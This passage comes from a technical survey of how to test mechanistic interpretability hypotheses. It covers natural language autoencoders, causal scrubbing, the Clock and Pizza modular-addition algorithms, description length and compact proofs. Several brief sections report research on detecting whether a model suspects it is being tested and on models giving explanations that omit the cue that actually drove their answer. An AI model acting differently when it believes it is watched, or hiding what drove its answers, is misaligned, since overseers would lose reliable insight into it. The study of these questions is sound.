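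Their other example is a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas, both phrases would score the same. Researchers had tested the role of the model's Texas feature by replacing it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". That test could have exposed a false account of the feature's role.

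Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that real phrases would not reconstruct an activation identically, so the second claim in a text may affect the score. But they argue that any improvement comes from moving the reconstruction closer to the original, not from the claim being true. In one of Anthropic's experiments, removing a true claim from a text usually increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the input increased it more than removing an unrelated one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the reconstructor can weakly distinguish true claims from false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the claims' closeness to the input explains the whole ordering. In any case, the experiment covered only claims about the input, not claims about what the model was doing.

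The difference matters because one of the method's main uses is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared test prompts with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. The texts changed as expected. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represents only a prompt's artificial style would respond in the same way. The results are compatible with both "the model believes this is a test" and "the model registers an artificial prompt", which could lead to different predictions about a realistic test.

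*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study, suggests that even the claims that identify an activation need not be true. The study trained two pairs of models on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from deliberately false summaries. The first pair reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first pair's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second pair's.

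The experimenters offer two explanations. The first is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. A pair trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which concerns the final word, reached 0.67. The second is that the false claims may vary with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. As with alignment maps, the translation is learned, so a good score shows only that some translation works. Rewording the texts lowers Anthropic's scores only slightly, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but rewording preserves the false claims, so the reconstructor could still be decoding them.

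These results come from a small model and a small training set. According to the same study, 64% of thematic claims, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were true for Anthropic's larger model. The larger model's texts were more truthful than the small model's, even though their reconstruction score was lower, with an FVE of only 0.61.

### Whether vague text can pass

A vague text can get a good score if it conveys whatever accounts for most of the variance. Suppose the general theme of a passage accounts for 60% of the variance in its activations. A text that conveyed the theme perfectly and nothing else would have an FVE of 0.6, which is within the range Anthropic reports.

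Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading such a score can be. In some language models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. If w is its share, then

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction accounted for about 99.9% of the variance in activations. A sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The study did not cover natural language autoencoders, and Anthropic scales all activations to the same length before scoring them, which may reduce the problem. But the fraction of variance explained (FVE) still gives more weight to directions with more variance, so a text's overall score does not show how well it captures the smaller distinctions.

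The defence is that training penalizes vagueness. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* points out that the reconstructor has to recover a particular activation, so a vague description gets a lower reward than one with more useful detail. Two experiments support this. When Anthropic's researchers compressed the texts to two or three sentences, the FVE fell substantially. In the study with false summaries, the researchers trained a verbalizer to end every text with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Training on reconstruction removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps, probably because the texts have a limited length and the sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor.

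FVE guards against broad descriptions better than a test with random silent examples, where "animals" and "dog breeds" score almost the same. But any detail that distinguishes one activation from another can raise FVE, even if the detail is false or unrelated to the activation's role. FVE also applies only to the full text. A reader who follows the advice to keep the themes and ignore the details ends up with a hypothesis that is more likely to be true but less specific, and that has not itself been scored.

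Šekrst and Geld suggest testing claims about an activation's role one at a time. A researcher changes the claim in the text and reconstructs the activation from both versions. If the reconstruction stays the same, the original score provided no support for the claim. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Anthropic used this method to turn the rabbit into a mouse. A vague claim would be hard to test this way because it would not predict any particular change.

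## Testing a hypothesis against refinements and rivals

Someone who suspects that a hypothesis leaves out a detail can add that detail and check whether the score changes. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* suggests making this a regular part of testing by having one person propose a hypothesis and an adversary look for additions that change its score considerably. If the adversary finds one, the hypothesis omitted something important. Redwood's researchers credit the idea largely to the Alignment Research Center.

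An ideal test would check hypotheses about networks the way the program Lean checks mathematical proofs, never accepting a false one. Redwood's researchers suspect that no efficient procedure can do this. They regard reasoning about networks as defeasible, meaning that a conclusion can be reasonable on the evidence so far and still be overturned by a further fact, and the adversary looks for such facts.

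### Joining two hypotheses

The adversary's additions form a second hypothesis, and the experimenter tests the join of the two. The join permits a replacement only if both hypotheses permit it. The experimenter can also construct the join by giving the two interpretation graphs the same shape and letting each node hold the values from both. Suppose a node records whether a number exceeds 3 under one hypothesis and whether it is even under the other. Under the join, the node records both, so the procedure may replace 5 with 7 but not with 6.

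Adding a claim to a hypothesis can expose a gap in it, as the earlier example of omitted inhibition shows. The hypothesis that only copying matters gives the right total of 5 because the two contributions it omits cancel out: a separate mechanism adds 2 and an inhibiting component subtracts 2. Suppose an adversary adds the claim that the inhibiting component matters. Under the join, that component's activation can no longer be replaced with one from a sentence with other names, so its −2 remains while the separate mechanism's 2 is still lost, and the total falls to 3.

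| Detail the adversary adds | Logit difference after scrubbing | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| The inhibiting component matters | 5 − 2 = 3 | 60% |
| The separate mechanism matters | 5 + 2 = 7 | 140% |
| Both matter | 5 + 2 − 2 = 5 | 100% |

Adding everything that was missing from a hypothesis restores the network's normal behaviour and score, so an adversary must add only part of the truth to expose a cancellation. A full correction is enough when the score already differs from the original. In the guessing game with hashes, the false hypothesis raised the average from 0.25 to 2.625. If an adversary adds that the answer depends on the mode, the procedure can no longer replace HARD inputs with EASY ones, and the average returns to 0.25.

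### Rewrites that do not fit together

The adversary may need a different rewrite of the network's graph from the one the hypothesis uses, and sometimes the two rewrites can't be combined. For example, if a hypothesis about sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) merges the last two components, the adversary can't add that the third component matters, because the graph no longer contains it. Undoing the merger would solve this case. But if the hypothesis replaces the whole network with a lookup table, no part of the table corresponds to a particular attention head.

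Redwood's researchers call this "a pretty bad problem" because rewrites seem very important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it. Restricting the adversary to the graph chosen by the hypothesis's author would not help, since the author could then protect the hypothesis by choosing a graph that cannot express what it omits.

### Choosing the worst replacement

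One of Redwood's researchers later suggested judging a hypothesis by its worst result among the experiments it permits, and considered this equivalent to joining the hypothesis with an adversary's. But choosing individual replacements can be a harsher test than any join, because the procedure still draws at random from the inputs that remain permitted after a join. An experimenter could instead pick the most damaging input in each group and use its activation every time.

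In the model that adds 2 to a sum, an adversary can't expose the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last number. Whatever the adversary joins to that hypothesis, random draws turn 1 into −1 as often as they turn −1 into 1, so the error still averages 2. An experimenter can expose the mistake by always replacing the last number with 1. The error is then 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, which raises the average to 3.

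However, the worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. If a network is noisy, even a true hypothesis can do badly, because the experimenter will pick the most harmful noise for each input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used a milder version of this test to evaluate published circuits. In each sampled pair, they took all the activations outside the circuit from one replacement input, so they did not search for the worst combination of several inputs.

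Neither method can reject a hypothesis that is true but too coarse. In the parity network, every replacement permitted by "one node computes parity" leaves the answer correct, so no choice among them can produce a wrong answer. A join can only remove permitted replacements, and the pass-through hypothesis has none to remove. Testing a coarse hypothesis requires replacements that only a more specific version of it would permit.

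### Experiments on which rivals disagree

To find such replacements, a researcher can list the mechanisms that the coarse hypothesis covers, then look for an experiment that would give different results under different mechanisms, and run it. For the parity network, the list might contain the true pairing, in which P is x₁ ⊕ x₂, and a false one, in which P is x₁ ⊕ x₃. The inputs 1000 and 0100 have the same value of x₁ ⊕ x₂ but different values of x₁ ⊕ x₃. If the researcher runs the network on 1000 but replaces P's activation with the one from 0100, the answer should stay the same under the true pairing and flip under the false one.

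*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which rival hypotheses have different practical consequences. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and one neuron controls the choice. In the model's training data, all doctors are male and all males are doctors, so the neuron could represent either profession or gender. Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Separating the two requires a sentence unlike those in the training data, such as one about a woman who is a doctor, on which the neuron should be active only if it represents profession.

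Many studies stop before this step. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that researchers often find a component that affects a behaviour without specifying how it works. They cite work on factual recall in which locating the layers that carry a fact did not mean that editing those layers would change the fact effectively. The hypothesis that these layers carry the fact is compatible with several mechanisms, and an edit may work under one but not another.

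### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known case of two rivals under one description comes from networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Many of these networks learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, and usually on several circles at once:

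(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that differs between circles

"The network adds numbers by placing them on circles" is true of all these networks, but two algorithms fit it. The Clock, which earlier researchers had found, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

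The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points instead. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three are on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to identify the line, like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values and no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The score for an answer c is

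|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on the dial, their midpoint is the centre, so the algorithm can't find the sum. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

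### Measurements that separate them

Zhong and colleagues derived predictions from the two formulas and compared a network with ordinary attention, which can multiply, to one with constant attention, which can't because it gives every position the same weight.

Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the representation of a with how it responds to small changes in the representation of b. The two responses are identical in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the representations, but can differ in the Clock, where each number's effect depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low for the Pizza because the correct answer's score depends on a − b. The researchers also tested whether accuracy depended on a − b when networks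 were restricted to a single circle.

| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Low | Near 100% | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with one circle | Same for every a − b | Zero for some a − b | Same for every a − b | Zero for some a − b |

The network with constant attention matches the Pizza on all three. With single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas differ by just one factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza. A researcher who tested only the Clock might have been wrongly satisfied with 75%.

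The other network matches the Clock less closely. The Clock formula gives the two responses a similarity of cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs, so 33% fits neither algorithm exactly.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention was set at different points between constant and ordinary. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. The transition was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Some networks may combine both algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task used circles, and the researchers left the methods of the rest for future study.

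### A dispute about the list of rivals

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally. They studied the inputs to neurons in the layer after attention, which are well approximated by

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

They grouped neurons that share a value of w. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the group receives only the sum of the two representations, as in the Pizza. If φ and ψ are independent, the group still represents a and b as separate points on the circle. They prove that the Clock's representation cannot arise in either case. They also examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. In a group of neurons from each network, including the supposed Clock, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the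 variance, as expected for the Pizza.

Their comparison included a design with no attention, which receives the two representations side by side. Its neurons keep a and b separate, so it is neither a Clock nor a Pizza. But it has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so the 2023 measurements would classify it as a Clock. Those measurements can rule out a proposed algorithm, but they can't show that a network uses one nobody has proposed.

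The evidence that the two kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm is less conclusive. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most strongly. On a measure of distance between distributions, the two attention designs were only 0.03 apart, while the design that keeps separate points for a and b in its first layer and the one that doesn't were 0.29 apart. But the attention designs were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, which the researchers classify as a very strong difference. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also had an extra term that depends on a + b, as in the Clock. The results fit a mostly Pizza-like first layer to which ordinary attention adds a weaker Clock-like part.

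An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the Clock and the Pizza at a coarser level. A group of neurons with k = 15 favours answers about four apart, because 59/15 is 3.93. Groups with other values of k favour other spacings, and together the groups single out the sum. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. At this level the two algorithms are the same, so the experiments that separate them matter only to someone who needs the finer description.

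### Standards that require discriminating evidence

In some recent work, researchers accept a claim only after comparing it with a rival. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a language model reuses what caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue made the three main models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

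Three kinds of evidence could suggest that the explanation still uses the cue internally. Eftekharizadeh paired each kind with a rival account in which the cue's content plays no part, and with a control to test that account.

| Evidence | Rival account | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for any text | Random components of the same kind and layer |
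| Activations copied from the answering stage change the explanation | Any foreign activations would | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The model does not use that direction | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels |

The first two kinds of evidence failed. The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of random ones, below the required factor of 2. Copied activations shifted the explanation by 0.194 when they carried the original cue and by 0.189 when they carried a different one, so the shift barely depended on the cue.

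For the third kind, the test compares the control direction's effect, θ₀, with the cue direction's effect, θ:

R = |θ₀| / |θ|

The claim passes only if θ clearly differs from zero, the upper end of the 95% interval for R is below 0.5, and θ₀ is close to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction predicted the cue almost perfectly. Removing it had more effect than removing a random direction with similar statistics, which would have supported the claim if that had been the only control, but the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. In the other two main models, the effect was undetectable or negligible.

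A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the experimenter replaced the cue information instead of removing it, but the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled one, so its size could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failure only that the claim is "not established", since the explanation could use the cue by a route the test did not cover. The largest effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, so the study is more informative about the controls than about how models explain themselves.

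Lee and colleagues propose a broader standard, under which claims about a network's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In the doctor example, both readings of the neuron can meet the first two requirements, and we can decide between them only by testing their predictions on new kinds of sentences. The researchers rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention maps, by judgement rather than measurement, and find that none clearly meets all three.

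### Grading experiments designed by AI agents

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) graded how well AI agents design such experiments. Their benchmark has 84 small transformers with known circuits, containing 163 components in total. For each component, an agent observes its activity, proposes a hypothesis, plans an experiment and runs it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total.

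Human raters gave a plan 2 points if it "cleanly distinguishes the hypothesis from nearby alternatives", 1 if it was relevant but left important alternatives open, and 0 if it did not test the hypothesis. One plan that scored 1 was for a head that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the model's answers got worse. This would show whether the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all earlier tokens or mainly to the x's.

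The table gives the average plan score for 17 components, along with results for the whole benchmark.

| Model running the agent | Plan score (out of 2) | Code that ran without error | Description quality (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 |

GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments but often failed to run them, which probably limited its descriptions. The plan scores are also less reliable than the description scores. The two raters' agreement was only 0.37 for plans, against 0.83 for descriptions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People evidently find it hard to agree on whether an experiment separates a hypothesis from its rivals.

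Skipping the experiments lowered description quality by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the agents' success on these small circuits came from their first guesses. Guesses were less reliable on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of ten components correctly and Gemini described only one. Gemini often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

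Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the benchmark tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same Claude model, without prescribing any steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 tasks, and in four others it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as the structured agent did, in about 77% of cases. A correct description of a circuit's task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has examined the circuit's mechanism.

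## Measuring how much a hypothesis says

The study of AI agents found that human raters often disagree about whether an experiment separates a hypothesis from its rivals. A measure of specificity that anyone could calculate would avoid such disputes. Researchers have proposed measuring specificity by the amount of randomness a hypothesis lets a test introduce, the length of a description based on it, or the length of a proof that relies on it.

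### Entropy

Redwood's researchers wrote in the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* that they did not know how to encourage specific explanations. They tentatively suggested a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy, which measures randomness in bits. For example, a random choice among eight equally likely inputs has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The inputs in a scrubbed run are most random when the hypothesis permits every replacement, and forbidding replacements lowers their entropy.

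A theorem in the same appendix gives a simple way to calculate this. For a fixed reference input, the number of bits the test may vary is

H = sum over all steps of (entropy of what the step receives − entropy of what it passes on)

Each step therefore adds the information it discards. In the true account of the four-bit parity network, P and Q each receive a four-bit input and pass on one bit. R receives two bits and passes on one.

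| Hypothesis | Calculation | Bits the test may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Every node carries the whole input | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| One node computes parity | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| True pairing | (4 − 1) + (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) | 7 |
| False pairing | (4 − 1) + (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) | 7 |

Seven bits correspond to 2⁷ = 128 equally likely combinations of inputs, compared with eight combinations for the single node and one for the pass-through hypothesis. The first three hypotheses all scored 100%, and the entropy shows how specific each one is. It doesn't show whether a hypothesis is true, since the false pairing also has seven bits and failed the test.

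A budget would limit how many bits a hypothesis can remove from the inputs used to test it. The test of the true pairing uses one input for P and another for Q, which together have at most eight bits. Both pairings reduce this by one bit. The single-node hypothesis reduces it by five, because it forces P and Q to share an input, and the pass-through hypothesis removes all eight. With a budget of two bits, an experimenter would reject the two coarse hypotheses, single-node and pass-through, before running any test.

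This comparison requires using the same graph for all four hypotheses. If P, Q and R form a single node that receives one input, the maximum is four bits, and the single-node hypothesis reduces it by one, just as the true pairing does. An analyst could also rewrite the network as the average of three identical copies of itself and claim that each copy computes the parity. Each copy could receive a different input, so the test could vary 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 bits. That is more than the true pairing allows, although the hypothesis still describes nothing inside the network.

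The entropy also depends on the dataset. If the network received ten more bits that it ignored, the single-node hypothesis would have 13 bits of entropy and the true pairing 27. The ten extra bits reflect only one claim, that these inputs don't matter, but the true pairing's entropy counts it twice.

### Description length

The principle of minimum description length, which dates from 1978, combines specificity and accuracy in one number. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) gives its common two-part form:

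total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis M. L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already knows M, so it covers whatever the hypothesis leaves open or gets wrong. The best hypothesis has the smallest total, L(M) + L(D | M).

Suppose the data are the values of P, Q and R on all 16 inputs. Listing them takes 3 × 16 = 48 bits. Suppose also that each formula in a hypothesis takes 10 bits to write down, and that correcting a formula that is often wrong takes one bit per input.

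| Hypothesis | Formulas | Remaining data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| R is the parity | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| True pairing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| True pairing with an unused step | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| False pairing | 30 | 32 | 62 |

The vague hypothesis takes few bits to write down but leaves P and Q to be listed. The unused step, which might check whether x₁ equals x₃, adds 10 bits and saves none. The false pairing is worse than no hypothesis. A lookup table could get a perfect score from causal scrubbing, but it gains nothing here because it is just the original list.

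Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, reach a similar formula from the philosophy of science. The physicist David Deutsch argued that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily adjust them to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data according to the explanation and k(E) is its complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is the two-part length with the sign reversed. The true pairing passes this test for the two obvious edits. Deleting the formula for P saves 10 bits but requires 16 to list its values, and adding an unused step costs 10.

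The result depends on which data are described. If the data included only the network's final answers, "R is the parity" would need 10 bits and the true pairing 30, so the coarse hypothesis would give the shorter description. The result also depends on the description language. If each formula took 20 bits, the true pairing would need 60 and the plain list would be shorter, although with more inputs the formulas would again be shorter than the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that simplicity can mean few entities, a short description or a short program, and that these measures can rank explanations differently.

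### Short descriptions of features and parameters

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to use few features at a time, on the assumption that this makes the features easier to interpret. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes minimising description length instead and tries this on images of handwritten digits. Sparsity usually shortens a description, but a dictionary with a separate feature for every image would need only one feature at a time and still be as long as the data.

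Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the principle to a network's parameters. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method splits the parameters, θ, into components P₁, P₂ and so on, and trains the components to have three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original parameters, so the squared difference between θ and ΣP_c should be small.
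- **Minimality:** on each input, the few components that matter most should reproduce the network's output by themselves.
- **Simplicity:** the components in use should have a low total rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions their matrices act on.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a successor of the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these pieces at each position in a text.

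The new method also discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs. Its penalty for a piece that matters n times in a batch of data is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). A piece that matters 512 times has a penalty of about 4,609, while two pieces that matter 256 times each have a total penalty of about 4,099, so splitting the piece in two lowers the penalty. The researchers argue that a piece used more often needs more bits of precision because any error in it affects more outputs.

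If a hypothesis is scored only by how few components it uses on each input, a lookup table scores well. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a table with a separate component for every training input, chosen to give the right output on that input alone. Each input would need just one component, and the table could be built without looking inside the network. They exclude such tables by requiring that any combination of the unimportant components can be removed without changing the output. A lookup table fails this requirement because leaving in a component that belongs to another input would usually make the output wrong.

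The decomposition meets this requirement only partly. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers don't think a decomposition should survive every such attack, since the worst case can again exploit random noise, but they expect much greater robustness is possible.

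Even without an attacker, the short description loses accuracy. Using only the pieces marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The figure of 205 pieces per position is also a count of the parameters in use, not the number of steps in an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation, which they say has no principled general measure.

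### Proof length

A third approach is to ask what a hypothesis lets someone prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for proofs that a network's average score is at least some number b:

average of f(correct answer, network's answer) ≥ b

Here f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. Each proof contains a general argument that a certain calculation gives a valid bound for any network of this design, and a record of that calculation for the network being studied. The record is by far the longer part, so the number of arithmetic operations in it is a good measure of the proof's length.

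Without understanding a network, one can prove immediately that its accuracy is at least 0%, or prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input. The second proof, like a lookup table, is as long as the list of inputs. Understanding the mechanism makes it possible to treat many inputs as one case and get a useful bound from a shorter proof.

Gross and colleagues demonstrated this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴, or almost 17 million, possible inputs. Each network has a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks. The table gives averages for four of the strategies, with operations and open parameters rounded to powers of two.

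| How the proof handles the network | Operations | Open parameters | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also groups numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention pattern | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |

The second strategy works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and one other value, it is also right when several other values are mixed together. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order. This shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The third strategy uses the finding that attention grows with a number's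 size and barely depends on the last number in the input to assume the worst about all sufficiently small numbers at once.

"Open parameters" are the values one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the hypothesis were right. Gross and colleagues call them unexplained dimensions. The brute-force proof leaves 2³⁰ of them, one for each of the 64 possible answers on each input. This count is close to a direct measure of specificity, since a hypothesis that leaves fewer values open is compatible with fewer networks. Shorter proofs generally left fewer values open, though not always, as the last two rows show.

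Shorter proofs also gave weaker bounds, because a proof has to cover the worst case wherever the hypothesis is slightly wrong. Scores in causal scrubbing similarly fell when researchers added detail. Among similar proofs on different networks, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the simplified attention pattern more closely. The length of a proof is therefore some indication of the hypothesis's specificity, and the tightness of the bound is some indication of its faithfulness to the network.

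The main obstacle is error without known structure. Suppose a hypothesis is off by 0.1 in each of 100 places. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they typically add up to about 1. But unless a proof rules out that they all have the same sign, it must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues met this problem in the attention pattern, which comes from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product caused little error, but when they simplified each matrix first and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that arguments about typical cases might have to replace strict proofs.

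### Rival accounts of group operations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival hypotheses about networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure in which any two elements have a product. The main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one and then the other.

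Two earlier teams had studied such networks and reached different conclusions. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neurons respond to cosets, sets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to third place". In their account, each neuron helps to exclude one such set, until only the right answer remains.

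Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not specified how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. The coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. Stander's team had supported the coset account with interventions on the network, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that could not work that way, the results pointed in the same direction.

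Their own account is more specific. In four dimensions, one can place five points at equal distances from one another, and each rearrangement of the five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the points. According to the new account, the network has at least one neuron for each of the 5 × 5 ordered pairs of points, and their contributions fit together symmetrically. An ideal network of this kind treats all 14,400 inputs alike, so a proof has to run it on only one of them. The proof then limits how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. An input counts as proven correct if

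the ideal network's lead for the right answer > the largest possible difference between the two networks

The researchers trained 100 networks and tried to prove a bound for each.

| Basis of the proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The new account's bounds averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The failed proofs led the researchers to notice that 45 networks did not fit the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The other 55 networks averaged 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall average. The proofs therefore failed on the networks that the hypothesis did not describe.

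The coset account's 0% is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. Finding a good compact proof is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because a better prover might get a higher bound from the same account.

Unlike the earlier accounts, the new one also explains why networks learn one of the group's two four-dimensional sets of matrices much more often than the other. Five points are enough for the common set, so the network needs 25 neurons, while the other set requires at least ten points and therefore 100 neurons.

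### From small networks to larger ones

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used the same standard to refine the Pizza algorithm for modular addition. Earlier researchers had shown that the network's MLP layer doubles an angle, but only by running it on every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues count that as no understanding of how the layer works. They found that its neurons approximate an integral:

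∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos k(a + b − c)

where φ runs over a full circle. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, at its own value of φ. As the formula requires, the angle in each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. The researchers could then limit the layer's error from the widths of the rectangles, with an effort that grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible inputs to the sum. They did not have to run the layer on all 59 × 59 pairs.

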